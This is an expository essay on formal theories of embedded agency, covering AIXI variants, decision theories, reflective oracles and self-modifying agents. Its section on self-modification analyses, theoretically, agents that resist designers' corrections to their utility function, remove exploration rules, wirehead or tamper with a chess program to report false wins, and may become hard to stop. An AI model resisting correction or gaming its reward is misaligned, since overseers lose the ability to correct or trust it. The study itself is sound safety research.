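Everitt and colleagues instead add a hidden state s, which can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's model μ includes probabilities for the agent's own actions. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box, and the model gives one-boxing a probability of 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. These numbers are the agent's beliefs about itself and do not restrict what it can choose. Every action needs a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an event with probability zero.

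The agent can use this model in three ways to predict the next percept e:

- Causal: Σ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)
- Action-evidential: Σ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)
- Policy-evidential: Σ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

Each sum runs over the hidden states. All three agents use past actions as evidence about s. The action-evidential agent also uses the action it is considering, and the policy-evidential agent uses everything it would do for the rest of its life, including its responses to percepts it may never receive. Causal decision theory has no separate policy version. Everitt and colleagues prove that considering future actions makes no difference to it, since an action that the agent treats as an intervention provides no evidence about s.

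Evidential reasoning looks worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that half of all agents are infected, and that infected agents pet kittens 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones 20 per cent. Infection has a utility of −10 and petting has a utility of 1. The evidential value of petting is then −8 + 1 = −7, and that of not petting is −2. An evidential agent therefore does not pet the kitten, although petting does not cause infection. A causal agent uses the same 50 per cent chance of infection for both actions, so it values petting at −5 + 1 = −4 and not petting at −5, and it pets the kitten.

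The two evidential theories can disagree when an agent must decide before it takes the action that gives evidence about its condition. Suppose the agent can see a doctor today, which cures the infection but loses 4 units of utility, while an untreated infection loses 10 units today. Tomorrow the agent will meet a kitten, which it will not pet in any case because it is mildly allergic. The action-evidential agent estimates its risk of infection at 0.5, so it expects to lose 5 units without treatment and sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already counts not petting the kitten tomorrow as evidence that it is uninfected. This lowers its estimated risk to 0.2 and its expected loss to 2 units, so it stays at home.

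Everitt and colleagues programmed all three theories and ran them on five problems, including a different sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Does not sign, one box | Does not sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Does not look, one box | Does not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
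| Toxoplasmosis | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, does not pet | No doctor, does not pet | Doctor, pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract will make it prefer one box. It can then expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, while a known two-boxer can expect $11,000. An evidential agent would one-box without the contract, so it saves the fee. But it refuses to look into the box even for free, because after seeing the contents it would take both boxes.

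Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, the causal theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do badly in the toxoplasmosis problems, so they accept neither approach as final. The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. If the modeller removes the hidden state and treats the million as a random percept that follows one-boxing with probability 0.99, the causal agent one-boxes too. The two evidential agents behave as before, because they use only the probabilities of actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

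### Environments that read the policy or the program

Wyeth sorts theories of rational choice into three levels. Action theory is about choosing the best action, and it separates the decision-maker from the rest of the world. Causal decision theory belongs to this level, and AIXI is arguably its general solution. Policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may have information about the policy and respond to it directly, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Policy-evidential decision theory is an example. Agent theory is about choosing which agent to build, so the program and the hardware also matter. Bounded optimality belongs to this level.

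He finds action theory the most useful in practice and doubts that policy theory has many applications. He also questions policy theory's central assumption, asking why an environment that can see the agent's policy cannot also see the program.

One answer is that the predictor may only run the program and observe what it does, so it learns only about the policy. Wyeth notes that causal and evidential reasoning then tend to agree, because the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to each possibility and cares about the money the original receives. One-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if it is the original. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 · 1,000,000 − 0.5 · 1,000 = $499,500, even under causal reasoning. This argument fails if the predictor examines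 the agent's neurons or code without running them.

Games between programs show the difference between reading a program and reading a policy. Two programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A program can cooperate if the other player's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1, because the remaining copy would defect. The two copies therefore form an equilibrium, called a program equilibrium, even though defection is always the better move in the ordinary one-round game.

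If an idle line is added to one copy, but the text it compares the other player's code with is left unchanged, the altered program still responds to every opponent exactly as the original does. The two programs therefore have the same policy. But against the original program, a player running the original gets 3 and a player running the altered one gets 0. The altered program cooperates because the original's code matches its comparison text, while the original defects because the altered code doesn't match. Payoffs in this game are therefore a function of the programs, not the policies.

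A second kind of player cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such players can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different styles. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Let P be the statement that both players cooperate. If P had a proof, each player would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both players then find the proof and cooperate, provided their limit on proof length is high enough. If the proof system is sound, no such player cooperates with a program that defects against it.

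Adding an idle line to a program normally doesn't change how the proof-seeking player responds, so this player comes much closer to responding to policies alone. But if a program would cooperate and its code is too obscure for the player to prove this within the limit, the player defects, even though it would cooperate with a clearer program that has the same policy. No general method can decide whether two programs have the same policy, so an environment that reads code cannot always ignore everything except the policy.

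An environment that only runs the agent's program avoids this problem. Samuel Alexander and others call environments that can simulate the agent on hypothetical histories "extended environments". Such an environment can reward an agent for what it would have done in circumstances that did not occur. In the two-lever game, it could feed the history R0 to the agent's policy before the first pull and pay a bonus if the policy returns L. The switcher then gets the bonus and the odd switcher does not, although neither ever pulls R first. Ordinary environments cannot distinguish these two agents, but this one does, so here an agent must be defined as its whole table, including unused rows. The stored table and the Bayesian calculation still earn the same reward, because they give the same output for R0.

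Orseau and Ring pointed out that if an environment can depend on the agent in any way, then for every agent there is an environment that punishes only that agent. For example, a version of the two-lever game could give the switcher no reward and every other player a reward of 2, whichever levers they pull. No agent can then do well in every environment, and the best agent depends on how much weight the theorist gives to each kind of punishment. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

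### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

An agent that expects others to predict it may also need to predict itself, which AIXI does not do. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a mixture of environments, whose weights it updates on percepts. It also uses a mixture ζ of policies it might be following, whose weights it updates on its own past actions. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

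An example with three levers shows how this differs from full planning. L and R pay as before in worlds A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and S always pays 0.65. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to pull each lever on the second pull. Its expected second reward is then 0.55 whatever it does first, even though pulling L or R would reveal the world. Pulling S first is worth 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.2 and pulling L first is worth 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, so the agent starts with S rather than exploring, because it does not expect to use what it would learn. It prefers S again on the second pull, for a total of 1.3, while the best policy starts with L and has an expected total of 1.6.

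If the agent expects to make the best second pull with probability q and otherwise to choose at random, starting with L becomes better once q exceeds 1/7. Over a longer life, the agent could gain that much confidence from its record of past choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this process for an agent that plans k steps ahead and uses its self-model for everything after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict the results of k-step planning, planning another k steps on top of those predictions is roughly equivalent to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

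This works only if the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. The 2023 paper assumed this but, as Wyeth points out, gave no example in which the assumption holds. An example is hard to find because the agent's policy depends on its mixture of policies and is typically harder to compute than any policy in that mixture.

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which combines the two mixtures by applying Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that each hypothesis has to explain both. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the environment, much as in action-evidential decision theory. This is the most direct way to make AIXI model itself as part of the world. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

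Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture can fail in about the simplest environment possible, in which each percept is a copy of the action the agent has just taken. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero. In AIXI's ordinary mixture, that probability can never fall below the prior weight of the copying environment, whatever the actions are. The joint mixture has no such lower bound because its weights also depend on how well each hypothesis predicts the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts them well gains weight even if it predicts percepts poorly.

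The action sequence that causes the failure must be uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence. In deterministic environments, the failure disappears if one applies Solomonoff's normalisation to the mixture, since the normalised predictions of the percepts converge to the truth whatever the agent does. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open problem. The result therefore limits what one can prove about joint AIXI, but it does not establish that the agent would behave badly.

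### Reflective oracles

Both agents face the same obstacle. To learn about itself, an agent needs a hypothesis that describes it correctly and has positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI is not computable, so it lies outside its own class of hypotheses. Adding the missing policy to the class does not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains this with two players who each plan against a mixture of possible opponents. If the second player adds the first player's policy to its mixture, the second player's best policy may change. The first player then has to add that new policy to its own mixture, which may change the first player's best policy, so the second player's mixture may again lack the policy it needs.

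A reflective oracle ends this circle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses one that answers whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with a probability higher than a given number. The program may consult the same oracle, which can lead to a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the number in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and there is no contradiction.

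With such an oracle, theorists can define a class of environments that contains agents as sophisticated as the planning agent. Reflective AIXI plans against a mixture of this class and breaks ties at random where necessary, so its own policy belongs to the corresponding class of policies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that if every agent in such an environment uses Thompson sampling (drawing a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting on it for a time), their behaviour converges to an approximate equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) extends this work by constructing an equilibrium with a self-referential description, in which all players assume that the others are playing a best response to the strategies they are all using.

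At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a better computability guarantee than anyone has shown for AIXI, even though it can reason about agents as powerful as itself. The model still assumes unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how it treats an agent that improves itself.

### Playing against a copy

The embedded Bayesian agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a grain of truth to reason about agents similar to themselves. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a single probability distribution that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its hypotheses' weights on both. Before acting, it predicts its percepts conditional on the action, as an action-evidential agent does.

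Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs above. It gives weight w to universes in which its opponent is a copy that makes the same move, and weight 1 − w to universes in which the opponent tosses a coin. In either kind of universe, it considers its own two moves equally likely. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability (1 + w)/2, so its expected payoff is 1.5 + 1.5w. If it defects, the opponent cooperates with probability (1 − w)/2, so its expected payoff is 3 − 2w. Cooperation is better when w exceeds 3/7. An agent that does not treat its move as evidence gives the opponent a one-half chance of cooperating whichever move it makes, so it expects 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating.

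Unlike players in the program games, the agents in this example don't read any code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents the example as a generalisation of earlier work that gave players access to each other's source code. Agents may resemble each other because they have a common origin, like two AIs built from one base model, or because they arrived at the same solution independently. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a simplicity prior favours it.

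The paper describes Self-AIXI as still outside its world, because its beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. Wyeth finds that this independence makes surprisingly little difference. He argues that, with reflective oracles, the product of Self-AIXI's policy and environment mixtures gives every history the same probability as a single joint mixture, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can then approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not. The two positions are compatible. Over many rounds of varied play against a copy of itself, Self-AIXI could notice that the copy's move always matches its own, since an environment in which the percept copies the action is an ordinary one. In a single round it has no such record, and a constant factor in the prior can determine whether it cooperates.

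*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also concedes that an agent with ordinary beliefs can behave exactly like one of the paper's fully planning embedded agents. The ordinary agent needs only one hypothesis, the environment that gives each percept the probability the embedded agent would have given it. The paper calls this construction trivial because the ordinary agent is certain about its environment, while the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits. On the policy view, though, the two are the same agent. Their different beliefs are two explanations of the same policy, like the different priors that all make the switcher optimal. The difference in beliefs affects behaviour only if the agent uses its uncertainty for something else, such as exploring by Thompson sampling.

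### Sink or swim

Self-prediction can make an agent worse at planning. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to move from one island to another and can easily swim the distance. Staying put is acceptable, and drowning is much worse than staying. The best policy is to jump in and swim. But once in the water the agent could also choose to sink, and an agent that predicts its own actions may not be sure that it will swim.

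Suppose the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0. The agent jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.8 to swimming after the jump. If it starts with less confidence, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI does not have this problem because it plans the jump and the swim together and assumes that it will carry out the plan. But the same assumption keeps it from expecting errors when its hardware overheats, so Wyeth sees a trade-off between the two ways of planning.

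The convergence proof for Self-AIXI excludes such cases with an assumption that the 2023 paper calls "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion. In the island example, the assumption amounts to knowing that one will swim after jumping, without ever having jumped.

In July 2025 he proposed a replacement theorem for an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI, which uses a joint mixture with a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. According to the theorem, the agent's policy is close to optimal in a deterministic environment if the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own policy. An agent that chooses the best next action and expects to keep doing so would then need no other guarantee.

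Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaces the value of the agent's future behaviour with the value of the best available actions, and this step fails because the agent can underestimate actions it does not take. He thinks a "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The notice was still there in May 2026, and no post Wyeth published up to mid-August 2026 announces a repair in its title. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a convergence result for its own planners under additional assumptions about the mixture.

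The islands show how an agent's trust in itself can fail to help. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it follows its own policy, and that policy is to stay. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates it when the agent considers what would happen if it jumped. The prediction then comes entirely from the hypotheses that share the remaining one per cent. If they predict that the agent will sink, it stays on the island, which confirms its belief that it follows its own policy. Its policy also specifies that it would swim if it had jumped, but the agent can be wrong about this forever because it never jumps.

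## Agents whose policy can be rewritten

The agent on the islands keeps one policy for life, and so does the original AIXI, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. A robot's policy can be overwritten, because the robot could change its own code through a computer terminal, and an engineer or a falling rock could change it too.

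### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that can replace its own policy in any cycle. Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as a pull of L, and the other is the name of the policy that will choose the next action:

aₜ = (ordinary action, name of πₜ₊₁).

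A policy's name could be a program that an interpreter turns into the policy. An agent that wants to keep its current policy names it again in every cycle. The actions have to contain names because they could not contain the policies themselves. A policy is a function on histories, and if these histories included the agent's earlier choices of policy, there would always be more functions than policies to choose from. Some policies therefore have no name.

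In a second version of the model, each action sets the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. This allows the same changes in behaviour, since every policy is optimal for the trivial utility function that rewards whatever the policy does.

Learning does not count as self-modification here. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates how good each action is in each state and revises these estimates with experience. Its preferred action in a state can change, but a single function from histories to actions describes everything it does, including these changes. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer modifies itself in the model's sense. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also modify itself in this sense. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the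 rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Even an agent that rewrites itself acts as if it had a single policy. Suppose an agent in the two-lever game pulls L and installs the odd switcher for the second pull. The odd switcher pulls R after L0 and L after L1, so the agent behaves the same way as the switcher. Everitt and colleagues prove that every self-modifying policy has an "associated world policy", a fixed function from ordinary histories to ordinary actions with the same expected utility. This world policy exists because the initial policy and the percepts together determine every later replacement.

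The proof assumes that neither the percepts nor the utility function depends on the modifications. If that holds, an agent that modifies itself can still be identified with one fixed policy that covers its whole life, even though its program changes.

### Three ways to value a modification

Suppose an agent's present utility function assigns 0.6 per cycle to ordinary work. The agent could install a utility function that assigns 1 per cycle to everything. It would then have no reason to work, and its new life would be worth 0.1 per cycle under the present utility function. Each cycle counts 90 per cent as much as the one before (γ = 0.9). A modification affects the agent's actions from the next cycle on, so the agent does its ordinary work in the present cycle whatever it decides.

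Without the modification, the agent's expected utility is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The value of the modification depends on the utility function used to evaluate the future and the policy used to predict the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that differ in these choices. In the formulas below, u is the utility of the present cycle and V is the value of the rest of the agent's life.

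| Value function | Formula | No modification | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π)] | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γ · V(π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁)] | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent judges each cycle by the utility function it will have afterwards. The new function gives 1 every cycle, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent modifies itself. No policy can have a higher hedonistic value, since 1 is the highest possible utility in a cycle.

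The ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It expects to keep working after the modification, so it values both options at 6. The general theorem is that two policies have the same ignorant value if they take the same ordinary actions and differ only in a modification. An ignorant agent may therefore modify itself by accident, and in this example it would then get 1.5 instead of the 6 it expected. Agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions cannot affect the agent itself.

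The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions. It values the modification at 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 and refuses it.

The theorem for realistic agents is that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later installs also chooses optimal actions. If a successor would act badly after some percept, installing it would lower expected utility, because the agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability. An optimal policy would therefore not install it. The theorem covers only histories that the agent can reach. For example, a realistic agent may install the odd switcher after pulling L, because the odd switcher's bad entries apply only after a first pull of R.

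Hibbard had already shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict increase in value to do so. Under this requirement, even the ignorant agent above would leave itself alone, because both of its options have value 6. The newer theorem does not need the requirement, since a realistic agent will make only harmless modifications however it breaks ties.

A fourth combination judges the future by the later utility function and predicts it with the later policy. Everitt and colleagues remark that such an agent has the same incentive to modify itself as the hedonistic one. So of the four combinations, only the realistic value function makes self-modification safe.

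One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command and lose interest in chess. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. A realistic agent would not type the command, because it would foresee that its successor would play badly. The theorem does not rule out that a realistic agent would tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Like using a delusion box, this would change the agent's percepts but not the agent itself.

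### What a realistic agent refuses

The realistic value function does not depend on why someone wants to modify the agent. Suppose the designers find that they specified the utility function badly and actually wanted the life to which it assigns 0.1 per cycle. The agent still values the correction at 1.5 and its present state at 6, so it will resist the designers. Corrigibility researchers look for agents that would accept such a correction.

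An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function from people has a similar problem. If its utility function changes as it learns, it can score higher under its present function by turning itself into an agent that no longer learns. An agent may also remove a rule that makes it explore. Suppose the designers make the switcher explore by tossing a coin for one pull in ten, on average. Its expected reward is then 0.59 on the first pull and 0.95 on the second, or 1.54 in total. Removing the rule before the game would raise the total by 0.06, so a realistic agent would remove it if it could.

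Some modifications are useful, such as replacing the Bayesian calculation with the stored table, which saves time without changing the policy. Everitt and colleagues mention such improvements as a reason not to penalise all self-modification, since it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the good modifications. Their model does not reward the replacement either, because both programs are names for the same policy and computing time does not affect utility.

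The model also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every modification. This is a strong assumption for an agent that wants to become more intelligent, because it would have to predict what a more capable successor would do. The agent in the theorem, by contrast, starts with an optimal policy and cannot improve on it. The theorem therefore shows that an ideal agent would preserve its goals, but not that an agent could improve itself safely.

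### Code that the environment can overwrite

In these results, only the agent changes its policy. Orseau and Ring also let the environment change it. They start with a program that rewrites itself within fixed limits on time and memory. In each cycle, the program receives only the latest observation and must output an action and the program that will run in the next cycle. If it doesn't, default values are used instead.

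Since the program does not receive the full history, it can preserve information only by writing it into its successor. In a longer version of the two-lever game, the program that makes the third pull could use the result of the first pull only if an earlier program had copied it into the code. Learning therefore requires self-modification in this model, whereas in the model of Everitt and colleagues learning is not self-modification. The two models can describe the same pulls, but "policy" refers to the code that runs in one cycle in this model and to the rule that covers a whole life in theirs.

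Orseau and Ring's next model moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The program proposes a successor, and the environment returns the program that will run next. This may be the proposal, an altered copy of it, or something unrelated. Each program still runs on a computer of unlimited power outside the environment. Separate actions and observations are no longer needed, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Unlike AIXI, such an agent could in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code.

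Suppose a technician waits until the switcher has made its first pull and then, with probability 1/2, replaces its program with Steady's. In world A nothing changes, because both programs pull L again. In world B, the second pull now gets a reward only half the time. The switcher's value falls from 1.6 to 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 1.4. An observer could still calculate the probability of each pull after each history and call the result a policy, but that policy would describe the technician as much as the switcher. A theorist who wants to choose a good program needs to distinguish the program's behavior from the technician's intervention.

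### An agent that the environment computes

The last of the three models removes the outside computer, so the environment itself runs the agent's code. The theorist no longer needs to set a limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The only limit left is on the length l of the initial program, without which the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring compare l to the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The value of an agent is then

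V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

with the sum running over all possible πₜ, and the best agent is

π* = argmax of V(π₁) over all π₁ of at most l bits.

The symbol π now stands for the bits in some part of the environment's memory, rather than a function from histories to actions. The environment ρ gives the probability of the next contents of that memory, given all the earlier contents. The utility function u assigns a number to the sequence so far, and the weights γₜ, which add up to 1, determine how much each step counts. Actions and percepts do not appear in the equation. The theorist chooses the initial bits, and the environment determines how they change.

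Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. If the square is large enough, surviving may require the agent to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

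Suppose the equation gives the first step a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. A square with no defences has a heart that survives each step with probability 0.5, so its value is 0.5/2 + 0.5²/4 + … = 1/3. Another square deflects most of the gliders, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9, so its value is 9/11 (about 0.82). The equation selects the second square, though neither square has to calculate these numbers.

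Orseau and Ring remark that the utility function is part of the definition of V but need not be represented in the agent. The square that deflects gliders may contain no description of its heart and no number that falls when the heart is broken apart, so it is unclear whose utility the equation maximises. One answer is the utility of whoever selects the square. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment, so their choices result from its initial conditions too.

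I think the first answer is right as far as the equation goes, and it also applies to the switcher, whose five letters contain no rewards. This matters for self-modification. A typed command can change the chess agent's utility function, which would change its moves. Unless some of the glider-deflecting square's cells play a similar role, nobody can change its utility function this way. One can only change its cells and see what it does. Whether an agent will protect its utility function is therefore a question only about programs that contain a utility function and use it to choose actions.

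The boundary of the agent is also uncertain. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the agent's pattern may mix with its surroundings until nobody can say which cells belong to it. After the start, πₜ may only pick out the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, which could be the whole grid if, for instance, utility is the number of live cells anywhere. Orseau and Ring ask whether the agent's identity lies in the initial program, the utility function or the weights γₜ, and what it would mean for such an agent to die. They do not answer these questions, but they consider it an advantage that the questions can be stated in their framework. They concede that for narrow AI the framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

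### Corrupted actions

The environment can also interfere with an agent without rewriting its code. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. An AIXI controlling the robot would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

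Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 a cycle for working in a safe corridor. In a contaminated room, it gets 1 for lifting a piece of debris and 0 for dropping it, but radiation turns 60 per cent of its attempts to lift into drops, so an attempt yields 0.4 on average. After ten visits, AIXI's history might contain four lifts and six drops, all consistent with the rule that lifting gives a reward of 1 and dropping gives 0. AIXI therefore expects a reward of 1 if it enters the room and lifts, so it goes in again.

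As with the overheating hardware, more experience does not help, because AIXI plans its own actions rather than predicting them. It treats the six drops as moves somebody else might have made with its controller.

Wyeth and Hutter's repair, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", recalculates in every cycle which actions the agent would have chosen in the past. It begins with the action AIXI takes at the start, then works out what AIXI would have done after that action and the first percept, and so on up to the present. It replaces the actions recorded in the history with these intended ones. The robot's ten visits then appear as ten lifts, four of them rewarded. The agent learns that trying to lift in a contaminated room yields an average reward of about 0.4, so it stays in the corridor.

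If the corruption follows a computable rule, hardened AIXI receives the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that includes the corruption. Both agents choose their intended actions from the percepts alone, and the same corruption can then change those actions, as a faulty controller would in a video game. AIXI's hypotheses include such an environment, so the agent can learn about the corruption as it learns about anything else.

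Ordinary and hardened AIXI differ only in rows that neither would reach without interference, because the intended history is the real one if no action has ever gone wrong. In the two-lever game, the switcher always intends to start with L, so its hardened version treats R0 as L0 and pulls R, and treats R1 as L1 and pulls L. These are the odd switcher's entries, so the hardened switcher is the odd switcher. The rows that set it apart from the switcher begin to matter once something can turn the first pull into R.

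| Fault | Switcher | Odd switcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The wiring swaps L and R on both pulls | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| The wiring swaps L and R on the first pull only | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The hardened version does better if the fault is permanent, because it reasons from the actions it intended and never needs to know that the levers are reversed. It does worse if the fault occurs once, because it ignores that the first pull was actually R. A hardened AIXI with a long life and a universal prior could learn which kind of fault it has, but the switcher cannot, because its prior contains only worlds A and B. If the percepts also show the agent what its body did, hardening loses no information, because the agent can compare what it intended with what happened.

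The self-reflective agent that Wyeth proposed for the problem of self-prediction needs no repair to cope with random corruption, because it does not assume that it will control its later actions. But it would not correct for permanently swapped levers. If it wants L to be pulled, it selects L, even if the wiring always turns this into R.

Hardening might also help with the common objection that AIXI could drop an anvil on its own computer out of curiosity, because none of its hypotheses connect the computer with its choices. Engineers could first interfere with the computer in small, reversible ways. Hardened AIXI would learn that certain physical events make its actions differ from the ones it chose, and could infer that crushing the computer would do this permanently. It would still not represent the computer as producing its choices.

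Permanent rewriting fits the same description if the corruption ignores the agent's intended actions from some point on. Those actions then exist only as mathematics. After the technician has installed Steady, the switcher's table still specifies what the switcher would do, but no machine uses it. Another difficulty is that approximations to AIXI cannot recalculate the ideal actions exactly, so they may mistake an earlier error in their own reasoning for damage from outside.

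### The case against agents outside their world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant criticize AIXI more generally by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy "is playing real life", and the world she wants to improve contains her. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want one for agents like Emmy.

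"Embedded Agency" objects to AIXI because it explains rational action only for an agent much larger than its environment, not because no computer can run it. The paper compares its approach to that of a theorist who studies an idealised model to understand something that also matters for practical programs. An approximation to AIXI would approximate the solution to Alexei's problem, but Emmy has several further problems of a different kind.

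One problem is how an agent should evaluate an action it will not take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is then true in formal logic, where a conditional with a false condition always counts as true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can find this proof if it searches for long enough, and further reasoning does not correct the mistake.

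An outside observer can easily see that taking the $10 is right by replacing the agent with one that takes it and seeing that the new agent gets more. *Embedded Agency* points out that this replacement requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, "which is most of the work". Maximizing over policies relies on the same division, with the theorist choosing what goes into the hole.

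Demski and Garrabrant extend this criticism to Orseau and Ring, whose agent is fully part of its environment but whose definition of the best agent relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects a program to place in it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to decide how to think. The objection seems right to me if the equation is supposed to describe how an agent should reason, but weaker if it describes what programmers are trying to build, which is how Orseau and Ring present it.

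Wyeth accepts that AIXI is not an embedded agent but defends starting from it. Many research programmes on the foundations of agency start from AIXI, so he thinks it is worth finding out exactly where it fails. He also thinks the critics set a very high standard, since a rigorous theory of embedded agency would have to solve almost everything except alignment, the problem of giving a machine the right goals. Some problems of embeddedness, such as corruption of the agent's code, seem to have little to do with limits on computing power, so one can study them in agents without such limits.

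Wyeth and Hutter give another reason in their work on joint AIXI. Proving anything about an agent that uses one distribution over both its actions and percepts is so hard that they consider Hutter's decision to treat the two separately justified.

The disagreement is largely about whether correcting AIXI one failure at a time can lead to a theory of embedded agents. Hardened AIXI is evidence that it can, since it deals with a failure that looked fundamental by changing only what the agent does after histories it would not have produced itself. Self-improvement is a harder test, because an agent using the realistic value function has to compare its possible successors by what they would do, and it may be unable to work out what a successor more intelligent than itself would do.
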